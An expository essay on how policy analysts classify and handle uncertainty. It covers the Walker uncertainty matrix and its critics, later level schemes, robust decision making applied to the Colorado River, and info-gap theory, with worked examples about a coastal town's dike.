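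Another weakness is harder to repair. Sensitivity was measured with the model itself, so an input may look harmless because the model represents it badly. Van der Sluijs and colleagues raise this problem themselves for the rate at which nuclear fuel becomes scarcer and more expensive, which had a strength from almost none to weak and only a moderate effect. An input missing from the model, like KLM's transfer passengers at Schiphol, could not have had a card in Loosdrecht. A fuller report by Van der Sluijs, Potting and colleagues (2001) adds two checks that cover more than the inputs, a quality checklist and a comparison of the six energy models that the IPCC had used.

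Everyone who answered a survey afterwards wanted more such workshops, and 62 percent called this one useful and 38 percent very useful. These answers are evidence that experts found the discussion worthwhile, but not that it improved anybody's projections. The same research group was also not entirely sure how widely the method applies. The 2002 paper concludes that it works for complex models, while the 2004 catalogue lists among its weaknesses that it suits only simple calculations with few parameters. Both can be true if analysts first reduce a long list of parameters to a short one, but then the result depends on which parameters they keep.

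### A filled-in matrix for dirty air

Fine dust in the air, or particulate matter, comes from traffic, power stations, farms and many other sources, and its particles vary in size and chemistry. Studies consistently find more illness and death where there is more of it, but scientists do not know which particles cause the harm. Van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions*, filled in the Dutch matrix for this problem. They listed eight uncertainties, drawn from a May 2005 meeting of Dutch experts and a European Commission study, and used their own judgement to place them in the matrix.

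The row for model structure turned out to be the fullest. The table shows how they graded the items in that row.

| Uncertainty about model structure | Statistical | Scenario | Recognized ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which particles, or other causes, are responsible | | ✓ | ✓ |
| How many deaths fine particles cause | ✓ | ✓ | |
| How the risk differs between groups, such as age groups | | | ✓ |
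| Effect of long exposure on bronchitis | | ✓ | ✓ |
| How particles form from organic gases | | | ✓ |

The experts at the meeting ranked the first three items in this table as the most important. Only one of the three has a mark under statistical uncertainty, so the authors concluded that statistical methods alone would not be enough.

The first item shows why this matters to a regulator. European and American rules limit particles by size, which is easier to measure than chemistry. If diesel soot does most of the damage, cutting sulphur from power stations will lower measured fine dust but do little for health. Some of the harm attributed to the dust could instead come from bad housing, traffic noise or other burdens of living in poor neighbourhoods beside motorways, although attempts to correct for these have strengthened the evidence that the dust is harmful. A single death toll with a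 margin of error would hide both uncertainties.

The exercise is a limited test of the matrix, because the people who filled it in had helped to design it and nobody compared their advice with that of a team without one. Two labels in the published table, i and j, match nothing in the list of eight. The mismatch would have shown up in a second table of reasons, which the Dutch manual recommends.

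The agency's own experience is slightly better evidence that people will use such a tool. It made the guidance mandatory, trained its staff and set up a support unit. Van der Sluijs and colleagues report that by 2008 a growing number of projects, though not all, used the guidance in full, and the agency's reports explained uncertainty better than before. De Kwaadsteniet's complaint about unexplained digits had therefore had some effect, but better reporting does not mean that the models were better checked.

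### The critique of 2006

John Norton, James Brown and Jaroslav Mysiak published the first detailed criticism of the 2003 paper, and six of the paper's seven authors replied in the same issue. The critics agreed that analysts needed a common framework but doubted that the paper had provided one.

Norton and colleagues' broadest objection concerns the word "uncertainty". Some researchers use it for a feeling of doubt, and others include randomness and imprecision, which exist whether or not anyone has doubts. Norton and colleagues argue that a classification cannot create a shared language until its authors have discussed these meanings. But a team only needs its own members to agree on the word, and the Dutch guidance pursued this more modest aim with a glossary and written reasons.

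The 2003 paper promised help with managing uncertainty but gave no guidance on what an analyst should do after classifying an item as scenario uncertainty. Norton and colleagues conclude that the scheme does not meet its central aim. This criticism was fair to the paper but already out of date for the matrix, because two of the matrix's developers had helped write the Dutch catalogue two years earlier. The catalogue is an adequate first answer because it shows that the levels can guide the choice of method, although its loose pairing of tools and cells does not fully meet the demand for guidance.

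The scale runs from certainty to total ignorance, which the critics call "unrecognised ignorance". They object that if uncertainty is a state of confidence, total ignorance does not count as uncertainty, and that a person can be certain and wrong. The British officials who told sheep farmers to expect a three-week ban were quite confident, but they were totally ignorant that peaty soil would keep feeding caesium to the grass. On a single scale, they would belong near both ends at once.

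I think the critics have a point about the line, which is consistent only if it measures how a better-informed observer would judge someone's knowledge, not how sure that person feels.

The problem affects the table less than the line, because the table has no column for total ignorance and its three columns all describe things that people know they do not know.

The critics say that if statistical uncertainty means anything people can quantify, the scheme leaves out the methods between a bare list and a full probability distribution. Bounds divide values into possible and impossible, and rough sets add a middle class, "doubtful". Fuzzy sets give each value a grade between impossible and fully possible, and these grades, unlike probabilities, need not add up to 1.

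These descriptions are not weaker versions of one another. If an engineer knows that a measurement is never more than 10 centimetres off, its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) cannot be more than 10² = 100. But an engineer who knows only that the variance is 100 cannot put a limit on the error, since a rare one could be enormous. A distribution can also leave out information. The traveller who reached the airport within the hour on 190 of 200 drives has the same 95 percent success rate as somebody who did so on 19 of 20, but the second figure deserves much less trust.

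The definition of scenario uncertainty allows for bounds but not for a range of probabilities like the one the coastal town's engineers gave. This is a gap, but adding a separate column for every mathematical method would make the table classify how people express their knowledge instead of what they know. Versions of the scale from 2010 on redefined the levels between known odds and ignorance.

Uncertainties can interact, though filling in the matrix row by row may lead analysts to assume that they simply add up. In the fire-engine example, slow engines and busy companies together delayed help by more than the sum of their separate effects. Norton and colleagues point out that when uncertainties interact, it may be impossible to say how much of the doubt about a model's result comes from each source. The TIMER study supports this point, since the effect of many inputs there depended on other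 inputs. Walker and colleagues never claimed that uncertainties add up, and an inventory is still a sensible first step, but analysts have to run the model with several things changed at once before deciding which entries matter.

The critics also want analysts to separate how well a model fits the observations from how far they extrapolate beyond them. The dike engineers both fit and extrapolate when they fit a curve to a century of floods and use it to estimate the 100,000-year flood. The 2003 matrix has no row for extrapolation, so analysts end up recording this uncertainty under parameters or structure, where a good fit can hide it. Adding such a row would have been an easy improvement.

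As the critics complained, the modeller's matrix leaves out the decision maker's doubts. Someone has to turn a goal into a criterion and the criterion into something measurable. For air pollution, "protect people's health" becomes a limit on particles, and the limit becomes a number of micrograms of dust below a certain size. Each step can go wrong before any model runs. Afterwards, cost-benefit analysis or a similar method combines different people's preferences into one verdict, and that can go wrong too.

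The Dutch guidance captures part of this. Its checklist includes questions about who chose the indicators and what the alternatives were, and its matrix has a column for value-laden choices. An analyst can use that column to record that the choice to regulate by size favours some interests over others. But the column has only three grades, so it can show that values matter but not whose values they are or how different weights would change the decision.

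The grade also depends on who assigns it. Van der Sluijs describes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's argument that a scientific claim looks most certain to people slightly removed from the research. The researchers who produced it know its flaws, and people who distrust the whole enterprise doubt it most. A ministry official may therefore classify as statistical uncertainty what a modeller would classify as recognized ignorance, and the letters in the matrix will look equally orderly in both cases.

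## The levels redrawn, 2010 to 2019

Norton and his co-authors had complained that an analyst who classified an item as scenario uncertainty still did not know what to do next. Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010), in *Classifying and communicating uncertainties in model-based policy analysis*, redefined the levels by what analysts can still do with the alternatives, which may be possible futures, rival models or different sets of weights. They distinguished four levels:

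- **Shallow uncertainty**: analysts can list the alternatives and give each a probability.
- **Medium uncertainty**: they can list the alternatives and rank them by likelihood, but cannot say how much likelier one is than another.
- **Deep uncertainty**: they can list the alternatives but cannot rank them.
- **Recognized ignorance**: they cannot list the alternatives, and admit that they may be surprised.

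Medium and deep uncertainty divide the old scenario uncertainty in two. Shallow uncertainty is close to statistical uncertainty, which the 2003 paper limited to what statistics can describe adequately. *Uncertainty Terminology* (Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues, 2011), a guide for Dutch climate adaptation researchers, restates the new definition without that condition and accepts subjective probabilities. An expert's guess therefore gets the same level as a count from 700 years of floods, and a reader needs something like a pedigree score to tell them apart.

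Most writers use "deep uncertainty" more broadly, to include disagreements about models and values. Kwakkel (2017), in *Managing deep uncertainty*, begins with this broad definition and infers that people can list the possible models, futures and outcomes but not rank them. That doesn't follow, because someone who does not know how a new security hall will work may be unable to list the ways it could fail.

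### What a ranking is worth

An analyst can tell from the new levels which calculations are possible. With probabilities, the analyst can work out expected values or run a Monte Carlo simulation. With only a list of possible outcomes, the analyst can still use maximin or minimax regret. Neither rule works without such a list, so the analyst has to rely on policies that can be changed later. The new levels answer Norton better than the Dutch catalogue of methods did, because expert elicitation appeared in nearly every cell of that catalogue.

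The coastal town shows how useful a ranking can be under medium uncertainty. Suppose the engineers refuse to give probabilities but agree that a slow rise is the most likely future, followed by a fast rise, hardly any rise and a very fast rise. Any probabilities that fit this order are a mixture of four cases, in which the most likely future is certain, or the top two, the top three or all four futures are equally likely. For example, probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent are a mixture of the four cases with weights of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. If one policy does better than another in all four cases, it therefore has a higher expected value under any probabilities that fit the order. The table gives the town's average benefit in millions of euros.

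| Policy | Likeliest future | Top two | Top three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 4.75 |
| Low dike | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Sea wall | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The dike has the highest average in every column, so the town can choose it without any numbers from the engineers. A ranking isn't always enough to make the choice. If the engineers think faster rises are likelier, the dike's averages are 1, 3.5, 4.7 and 5.5, and the wall's are still 4. The choice between the dike and the wall then depends on how much likelier a very fast rise is, which the ranking doesn't include.

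A ranking, like the rule of equal probabilities, depends on how somebody divided the futures. If the engineers split the slow rise into two narrower ranges, each may rank below a fast rise.

The new scale still has no level for a range of probabilities. The town's engineers earlier put the chance of a very fast rise between 10 and 40 percent and treated the other three futures as equally likely. The very fast rise is the least likely future at 10 percent and the most likely at 40 percent. Because the engineers cannot rank it against the others, their uncertainty counts as deep, just as it would if they had no idea of the odds.

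### Disagreement as a kind of uncertainty

Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau also added ambiguity as a third nature of uncertainty, alongside lack of knowledge and variability. Ambiguity here means that people understand the same problem in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Ellsberg had used the word differently, for poor information about the odds.

The idea came from research on water management. Dewulf (2012), in *Uncertainty of a third kind*, gives the example of the Guadiana, a river in Spain and Portugal. Some people there see the problem as a shortage of supply. They say that agriculture needs water, that farmers have a right to pump it, and that sending water to another province makes the shortage worse. Others see the problem as excessive consumption. They say that farming is damaging a valuable wetland, that European Union policies favour unsuitable crops, and that farmers pump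 water illegally because nobody enforces the law.

A more accurate groundwater survey would reduce the lack of knowledge, and a longer rainfall record would describe the variability better. Neither would settle whether the problem is too little water or too much farming. Dewulf and Biesbroek (2018), in *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making*, therefore argue that more research is unlikely to reduce ambiguity, and that people need ways to bring their views of the problem closer together. This is mostly right, but research could resolve part of the dispute, such as how much illegal pumping there is, if both sides trusted the measurement.

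With the new category of ambiguity, analysts can record some of the decision makers' doubts that Norton and his co-authors had found missing from the 2003 matrix. But ambiguity fits the levels badly. Dewulf gives each nature of uncertainty its own scale. Lack of knowledge runs from perfect knowledge to total ignorance, unpredictability from completely deterministic to completely chaotic, and ambiguity from unanimous clarity to total confusion. A farmer and a conservationist on the Guadiana may disagree strongly while both feel certain, so a level of ignorance describes neither of them.

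### Four levels, five levels, then four again

The numbered levels also have a source in business strategy. In a 1997 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Hugh Courtney, Jane Kirkland and Patrick Viguerie, then at the consulting firm McKinsey, sorted the uncertainty that companies face into four levels. At Level 1, the future is clear enough for a single forecast. At Level 2, a few distinct futures are possible, depending for instance on whether parliament passes a law. At Level 3, the outcome could fall anywhere within a range, as with demand for a new product. At Level 4, which they called true ambiguity, managers cannot even set limits on the range of outcomes. The National Academies' *Incorporating Shock Events into Aviation Demand Forecasting and Airport Planning* (2024) still cites the article.

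Courtney and his colleagues based their levels more on the form of the possible futures, such as a range, than on how much is known about their probabilities. A river's highest flow in a year can fall anywhere in a range, which resembles their Level 3. But with a long record, engineers can attach probabilities to the possible flows, so Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau would class this as shallow uncertainty. Later versions of the policy analysts' scale take names from Courtney, such as "a clear enough future", but define most levels by how much is known about the probabilities.

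In his 2011 lecture, Walker matched four numbered levels with tools. At Level 1, the analyst assumes uncertainty hardly matters and finds the best plan with a method such as linear programming, which picks the best option within fixed limits. The analyst then varies the model's parameters to see whether the plan changes. A colleague of Walker's calls this "plan and pray". Level 2 uses probabilities, as in the work on New York's fire alarms, and Level 3 uses scenarios without probabilities. At Level 4, people know only that they do not know. Walker included no level for ranked futures, although he had helped to define one the year before. According to *Levels of Uncertainty* (2021), a blog post on quality management, he had also used four levels in another 2010 article, with Marchau and Swanson.

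Walker and colleagues brought the ranked futures back in their 2013 encyclopedia article, which has five levels. Their example is three forecasts of air travel, each assuming a different rate of economic growth, that analysts rank without giving probabilities. The article also includes rankings in words such as "likely" and "very likely", but these words can also stand for probabilities. The IPCC, for example, uses "very likely" to mean a chance of at least 90 percent.

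The article also applies the label "deep uncertainty" to both Level 4, where analysts can list futures but not rank them, and Level 5, where the future is unknown. It links Level 4 to parties who cannot agree and Level 5 to people who do not know. This conflicts with its definition of Level 4, which also covers analysts who lack the data to rank futures. The coastal town's engineers can list four futures but do not know the odds, so they fit Level 4 because they have a list and Level 5 because they do not know.

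The 2019 handbook by Marchau and colleagues returned to four levels and split the last one in two. At Level 4a analysts can still describe many plausible futures, and at Level 4b they know only that they do not know. Ranked futures disappeared again. The handbook also shows what each level means for the external forces, the system, the outcomes and the weights:

| Location | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4a | Level 4b |
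|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External forces (X) | A clear enough future | Several futures with probabilities | A few plausible futures | Many plausible futures | Unknown |
| System (R) | One model without chance | One model with chance | A few models | Many models | Unknown |
| Outcomes (O) | One estimate each | A confidence interval each | A limited range | A wide range | Unknown |
| Weights (W) | One set | Several sets with probabilities | A limited range | A wide range | Unknown |

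This table helps an analyst see that one problem can involve several levels of uncertainty. The coastal town may be at Level 3 for the sea, Level 1 for the strength of a concrete wall, and Level 4b for what its residents will care about in 2100.

The border between Level 3 and Level 4a is weak because it depends on the number of alternatives. The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 had four storylines and 40 numerical versions. An analyst who uses the storylines seems to be at Level 3, and one who runs all 40 versions seems to be at Level 4a, but they know equally little about future emissions. A better test is whether the analysts have good reason to think that a few scenarios cover what matters. Marchau and colleagues say that Level 3 assumes this, but the table shows only "a few" and "many".

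The row for weights can also mislead. Suppose 70 percent of the town's residents care most about cost and 30 percent about the view of the sea. An analyst who enters two sets of weights with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent would be treating a known disagreement as uncertainty. Probabilities make more sense when the town does not know which group will win the next election.

Marchau and colleagues also give everyday examples. Mail delivery is at Level 1, choosing a supermarket queue is at Level 2, and keeping an umbrella in the car in case of rain is a response to Level 3. But weather forecasts give a probability of rain, so a driver may know the odds and find it easier to ignore them. The umbrella example therefore describes how people act rather than how much they know.

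### Lining up the versions

The next table matches the versions by what analysts can say about the alternatives. If a version has no separate level for ranked futures, they appear at the level that fits best.

| What analysts can give | Walker and colleagues, 2003 | Kwakkel and colleagues, 2010 | Walker, 2011 | Walker and colleagues, 2013 | Marchau and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
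| A single forecast, with small variations | No separate level | No separate level | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Probabilities | Statistical uncertainty | Shallow | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| A ranking | Scenario uncertainty | Medium | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| A list | Scenario uncertainty | Deep | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 3 if short, 4a if long |
| No list | Recognized ignorance | Recognized ignorance | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4b |

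Total ignorance lies beyond the last row. The 2011 guide by Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues has the same five rows as the 2013 article. The guide calls the first row "recognized uncertainty", which is easy to confuse with recognized ignorance.

Unlike the other rows, the first does not describe a state of knowledge. Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues define it as admitting uncertainty without being able or willing to measure it. An analyst who has never tried to find the odds and one who has good odds but leaves them out could both be at Level 1. Marchau and colleagues limit the level to short-term decisions about well-understood systems, for which the past is a reasonable guide. This limit makes the level safer to use, but the analyst still has to show that the system is well understood.

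The later texts often credit the 2003 paper with more than it contains. Walker said in 2011 that it had defined his four levels, and Marchau and colleagues said the same of theirs in 2019. The 2003 paper has three levels between full knowledge and total ignorance, and none is numbered. Both later texts also trace the weights to the 2003 paper, although it deliberately leaves the valuing of outcomes to policymakers. A reader who sees "Level 3 (Walker et al., 2003)" cited therefore has to find out which later text the writer was using.

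### Inside and outside the model

Other researchers built scales on different principles. In *Don't know, can't know* (2011), the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the sociologist Hauke Riesch defined five levels of uncertainty in relation to a model. Three lie inside the model and concern events, parameters and the choice of model. The other two lie outside it, one for inadequacies that the modellers acknowledge and one for those that nobody knows about.

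The difference between the first two is easy to miss. Suppose engineers are sure that a dike has a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. They still do not know whether it will flood next year, which is uncertainty about an event. Other engineers think that the yearly chance is either 0.5 or 1.5 percent, and consider both equally likely. They are also uncertain about a parameter. Both teams give next year's flood a chance of 1 percent, but they should react differently if it happens. The flood is three times as likely under the higher figure, so the second team should now give that figure a probability of 75 percent. Its estimate of the yearly chance becomes

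0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.25 percent.

The first team will call the flood bad luck and keep its estimate at 1 percent. On the scale of Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, both teams have shallow uncertainty.

Doubt about which curve to fit to the flood data would be uncertainty about the model. Processes missing from the ice-sheet models would be an acknowledged inadequacy if the engineers know of them. The last level is close to total ignorance. One forecast can have all five kinds of uncertainty at once, each resting on assumptions that the next one questions. This is closer to Wynne's view that uncertainties lie beneath each other than to a line on which each item has one place. Spiegelhalter and Riesch rate confidence in the model as a whole with a scale borrowed from evidence-based medicine, which grades the quality of the evidence much as a pedigree score does.

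They also treat uncertainty as a relation between the thing in doubt (the object), the reason for the doubt (the source) and the person who has it (the owner). The first two correspond roughly to location and nature in the matrix, which has no column for the owner.

Software engineers use yet another scale, the orders of ignorance, which the software consultant Phillip Armour devised. It grades how aware people are of what they do not know:

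- **Order 0**: a programmer knows the answer.
- **Order 1**: she knows that she does not know something, such as how many customers will log in at once.
- **Order 2**: she does not know that she does not know. For example, it has never occurred to her that some customers have only one name.
- **Order 3**: her team has no good way to discover such gaps, because it never tests the program with real customers.
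- **Order 4**: she has never heard that ignorance comes in orders.

*Surveying Uncertainty Representation* points out that the higher orders all fall under total ignorance in the 2003 scheme. But the orders group together nearly everything that the 2003 scheme separates. For example, a programmer who knows the exact odds for the number of customers and one who has no odds at all are both at order 1. Order 3 is the most useful addition, because a team that finds itself there can start testing.

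RealKM (2021), a website on knowledge management, suggests treating uncertainty, awareness and ambiguity as three separate axes. This deals with Norton's objection that people can be certain and wrong. The British officials who expected a three-week ban on selling sheep had little doubt and little awareness, which are opposite ends of a single scale but can occur together on separate axes. But the officials could have placed themselves on the awareness axis only in hindsight.

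### Whose ignorance?

Texts about deep uncertainty often use the financial crisis of 2008 as their example. Walker puts it at Level 4 and calls it a Black Swan, Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for an extreme event that lies outside regular expectations and that people can explain only afterwards. But Walker also says, both there and in the encyclopedia article, that some people had forecast the mortgage crisis that started it. He doesn't name them, but there are well-known examples. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a conference in honour of Alan Greenspan that changes in finance might have made a catastrophic meltdown more likely, though he thought the probability was still small. In September 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini warned an audience at the Fund that a housing bust would lead to a deep recession.

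These warnings show that some people considered a financial meltdown possible, even if they had no reliable odds for it, so for them it was scenario uncertainty at most. The warnings do not prove that the crisis was predictable, because economists make many gloomy forecasts and some will come true by luck. Walker could also answer that hardly anyone expected a mortgage crisis in one country to cause a deep recession around the world.

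Greenspan's grade is different, because before the crisis he was totally ignorant of the flaw in his model. He does not fit Level 4 either, which requires knowing that one does not know. Walker's grade is better understood as advice about what Greenspan ought to have admitted than as a description of what he or Rajan knew in 2007. People can face different levels of uncertainty about the same event, as in the philosophers' story, where the turkey's death surprised the turkey but not the farmer.

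People can also have different grades of uncertainty about something because one of them controls it. Dewulf and Biesbroek describe how countries along the Nile are uncertain about each other's plans for major new projects on the river. A government that has decided to build a dam knows its own plan, while the countries downstream may only be able to list several possibilities, without odds. They can't reduce that uncertainty by studying the river, but they might by asking the government what it plans to do.

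When team members disagree about the level of uncertainty, *Levels of Uncertainty* recommends using the deepest level anyone proposes until evidence convinces that person otherwise. This is a sensible guard against overconfidence, and the record of alarms in New York would have persuaded most doubters to trust the odds for Box 2277. Where evidence is thin, however, the rule lets a single doubter set the level for the whole team. For example, a town that wants to put off building a dike could justify the delay by citing one adviser who insists that nothing is known about the sea.

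A simpler remedy is to write beside each grade whose judgment it is and when they made it. In the dike engineers' table, "recognized ignorance" for the missing ice processes would become "recognized ignorance, according to the dike engineers, September 2026". A glacier specialist could then object that her field had already narrowed the possibilities to a few, and the engineers would know whom to consult.

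## Methods that do without probabilities, 1993 to 2019

An engineer who classifies uncertainty about the ice sheets as "recognized ignorance" still has to tell the town how high to build its dike. From the 1990s, analysts at RAND, in Delft and in Israel developed methods for recommending a policy in such cases without first agreeing on probabilities.

In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND gave the definition of deep uncertainty that most later writers, including Walker, have used. It covers ignorance or disagreement about the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. This makes it very broad, since most public controversies involve disagreement about values.

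### Running a model without believing it

Part of the idea came from an argument at RAND, which was putting much effort into computer simulations of combat in the early 1980s. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and a British fleet sailed south, colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict the fighting before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying that their models gave insight, not predictions. The doubters wondered what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

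In 1993 Bankes distinguished two uses of a model. Analysts can try to put everything known about a system into one model, check it against reality and then use it in place of the system. If they cannot check it, they can still run it under many different assumptions and see which conclusions still hold. He called this second use exploratory modelling. The travel times of New York's fire engines are a small example. Of nine combinations of speed and number of busy companies, only the slowest speed with the most busy companies missed the four-minute target. A fire chief could use that fact without knowing how likely the combination was.

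Exploratory modelling resembles Monte Carlo simulation, in which the computer draws likely values more often, so the share of runs that fail estimates the chance of failure. In exploratory modelling the analysts instead spread the runs over everything they consider plausible. The share that fail then depends on how they spread the runs and does not estimate the chance of failure.

### Robust decision making

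Lempert and his colleagues at RAND turned exploratory modelling into a procedure for choosing policies, which they called robust decision making. It has five steps:

1. Decision makers, affected parties and analysts list the policies, the uncertainties, the results they care about and the relationships that connect them.
2. A computer runs each policy through a large and varied set of futures.
3. The analysts work out how each policy did in each future, often as regret, and look for the conditions that best separate its failures from its successes.
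4. They show the decision makers what each policy gives up in return for its strengths.
5. They redesign the weak policies, often by adding actions to take later, and run them again through the same futures and some harder ones.

Suppose the coastal town doesn't know whether the sea will rise 20, 50, 80 or 110 centimetres by 2100, or whether the property behind its defences will by then be worth €10, €30 or €60 million. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 possible futures. A low dike costs €10 million and holds back a rise of up to 60 centimetres. A sea wall costs €30 million and holds back all four rises. If the sea comes over the defences, the town loses all the property behind them. These figures are invented, like the town's earlier ones.

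If the sea rises by 80 centimetres and the property is worth €60 million, the dike costs the town 10 + 60 = €70 million and the wall €30 million, so the dike's regret is €40 million. The table gives the regrets in millions of euros. The last column is for a third policy that the engineers add later.

| Sea-level rise | Property | Futures | Low dike | Sea wall | Dike that can be raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
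| 20 or 50 cm | any | 6 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| 80 or 110 cm | €10 million | 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 80 or 110 cm | €30 million | 2 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 80 or 110 cm | €60 million | 2 | 40 | 0 | 3 |

The council decides to count a regret above 10 as failure. The wall then fails in the six futures where the sea stays low. The dike fails only in the two futures where the sea has risen by more than 60 centimetres and the town has also grown rich.

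The engineers therefore propose a low dike on a wider foundation, which costs €13 million. The town will raise it, for another €20 million, only if the sea has risen by 55 centimetres and the property is worth at least €30 million. In each of the twelve futures, this policy costs only €3 million more than the cheapest one. The result assumes that the builders can finish raising the dike before the sea rises the last five centimetres.

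The first dike fails in two of the twelve cases, but this doesn't give the probability that it will fail. The council can still calculate how likely a high sea and a rich town must be for the dike that can be raised to be the better choice. Let p be the probability of that combination. The first dike's average regret is at least 40p, and the regret of the dike that can be raised is always 3, so the dike that can be raised is better on average whenever p is above 3/40, or 7.5 percent. A councillor who puts p at 20 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent would both choose that dike, so they don't need to agree on p.

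Helgeson describes a similar calculation, by Casey Brown and colleagues, for the reservoirs that supply Boston. They started from a goal, a 95 percent chance of meeting all demand for water in any year, rather than from a forecast of the region's climate. They then calculated which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the existing reservoirs miss that goal. Climate scientists then have to give odds for only two conditions, too dry and wet enough. Helgeson points out that "too dry" covers everything from a slight shortfall to a disaster, so the analysts can say how likely failure is but not how bad it will be.

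In real studies the futures differ in dozens of ways, too many for anyone to find the failure conditions by looking at a table. Analysts often use an algorithm that starts with a box containing every future. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the cut that most raises the share of failures among the remaining futures, until the box holds mostly failures. The sides of the box then give the conditions for failure, which can be stated in one short sentence. A shorter description is easier to discuss but fits the failures less exactly.

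### Twenty-three thousand futures for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of its water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) equally between four upstream and three downstream states. In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the big dams, began studying how the river would cope until 2060.

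A study of the Colorado River combined river flows from measured records, reconstructions of earlier centuries and climate models with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. A model of the river system and its 12 reservoirs simulated each one month by month. The two most important tests were whether the upstream states sent at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year downstream, averaged over ten years, and whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet.

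Under the existing rules the river failed these tests in many futures. The downstream states were in trouble if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and included an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The study called this condition "Low Historical Supply" because it had already occurred in the past record, so even someone who distrusted every climate model had reason to worry about it. The upstream states failed only under flows that appeared in projections of a shrinking river, so concern about them depended more on trusting the models.

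The study then tested four packages of measures such as saving water on farms, reusing waste water and desalinating seawater. Each year a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow of the past five years, and started the next measure on the list when these fell below set thresholds. The study identified measures that did well in most futures as worth starting soon. Evan Bloom of RAND later used the same model to compare different thresholds. In one future he used as an illustration, acting on an earlier warning kept Lake Mead above 1,000 feet.

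The Bureau has kept the approach. In January 2026 it published a draft review of new operating rules for the river, whose appendix on method, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), describes future flow as deeply uncertain over the medium to long term. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach (Methods)* (2026), one proposal would probably let the water fall below a critical level of 3,500 feet if a ten-year drought averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Under this proposal, a repeat of those years would therefore probably bring the water below the critical level, and that finding doesn't depend on a forecast of the climate in 2050.

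Castle, Fleck and colleagues, who have long experience with the river's affairs, praised this part of the work as novel in a comment on the draft. Their praise is good evidence that informed readers find the method clear. It will take decades to find out whether the method leads to better rules.

Somebody still has to choose the variables and their ranges. RAND's analysts have tried to guard against a convenient choice by having a computer search for counter-examples. In a study that Lempert (2025) still uses as his demonstration in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, they compared carbon taxes with a combination of taxes and subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They assembled 1,611 futures that all reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. The combination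 did better unless climate damage was small or new technology spread with little friction. A program then varied the inputs that the analysts had not examined, searching for futures that would overturn this conclusion, and found none. The search covered only the model's 30 inputs, so it could not have found a future that depended on any other variable.

### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, wanted a method for people who have one best guess and no idea how wrong it is. His info-gap theory measures how large an error a policy can survive. For a policy q, the robustness is

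α̂(q, r) = the largest α such that R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α, ũ).

Here ũ is the best guess, u is the true value and R(q, u) is the result of policy q if the true value is u. The decision maker chooses r, the worst result he will accept. U(α, ũ) is the set of all values within a distance α of the guess, so it grows as α grows.

Suppose the town's best guess is a rise of 50 centimetres. In a new set of invented figures, if the sea rises by u centimetres, the dike brings a benefit of 10 − 0.08u million euros and the wall brings 6 − 0.02u million. If the town insists on at least €4 million, the dike is good enough up to a rise of 75 centimetres and the wall up to 100. The guess can be too low by 25 centimetres with the dike and by 50 with the wall, so the town should build the wall. If it insists on €5 million, the guess can be too low by 12.5 centimetres with the dike but not at all with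 the wall, so the dike is the better choice.

In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) objects that info-gap decision theory is neither new nor suited to its purpose. He proves that its formula is a special case of maximin, the rule of picking the policy with the best worst result. In his version, the decision maker chooses a policy and a distance α, and nature then chooses the worst u within that distance. The payoff is α if the result is still acceptable and zero if it isn't. His later paper *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that mathematicians already knew the formula as the "radius of stability".

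His more damaging objection is that the calculation tests only values near the best guess. It stops at the first failure, so the wall's robustness is 50 centimetres whether the sea could plausibly rise by one metre or by five. When uncertainty is severe, the guess is likely to be poor, and the values near it are then a poor sample of what might happen.

In an example from Sniedovich, an investor divides money between two securities and needs a return of 10. If the best guess is that the securities will return 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60 percent into the first. If the guess is 20 and 10, everything should go into the first, and if it is 10 and 20, everything should go into the second. The method would not help an investor who could not choose between these guesses.

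Ben-Haim (2010) replies that info-gap analysis is not local, because the sets usually grow without limit and nobody has to set a boundary. He also denies that the method is maximin in practice. To use maximin, the town must first decide how far the sea-level rise might differ from its guess. If it settles on 20 centimetres either way, the worst results are €4.4 million for the dike and €4.6 million for the wall, so it builds the wall. Neither option guarantees €5 million within that range. If the town needs that much, it builds the dike under info-gap, because the dike delivers €5 million over a wider range of rises. Ben-Haim adds that under certain conditions the more robust policy is also more likely to succeed, even though nobody knows the probability.

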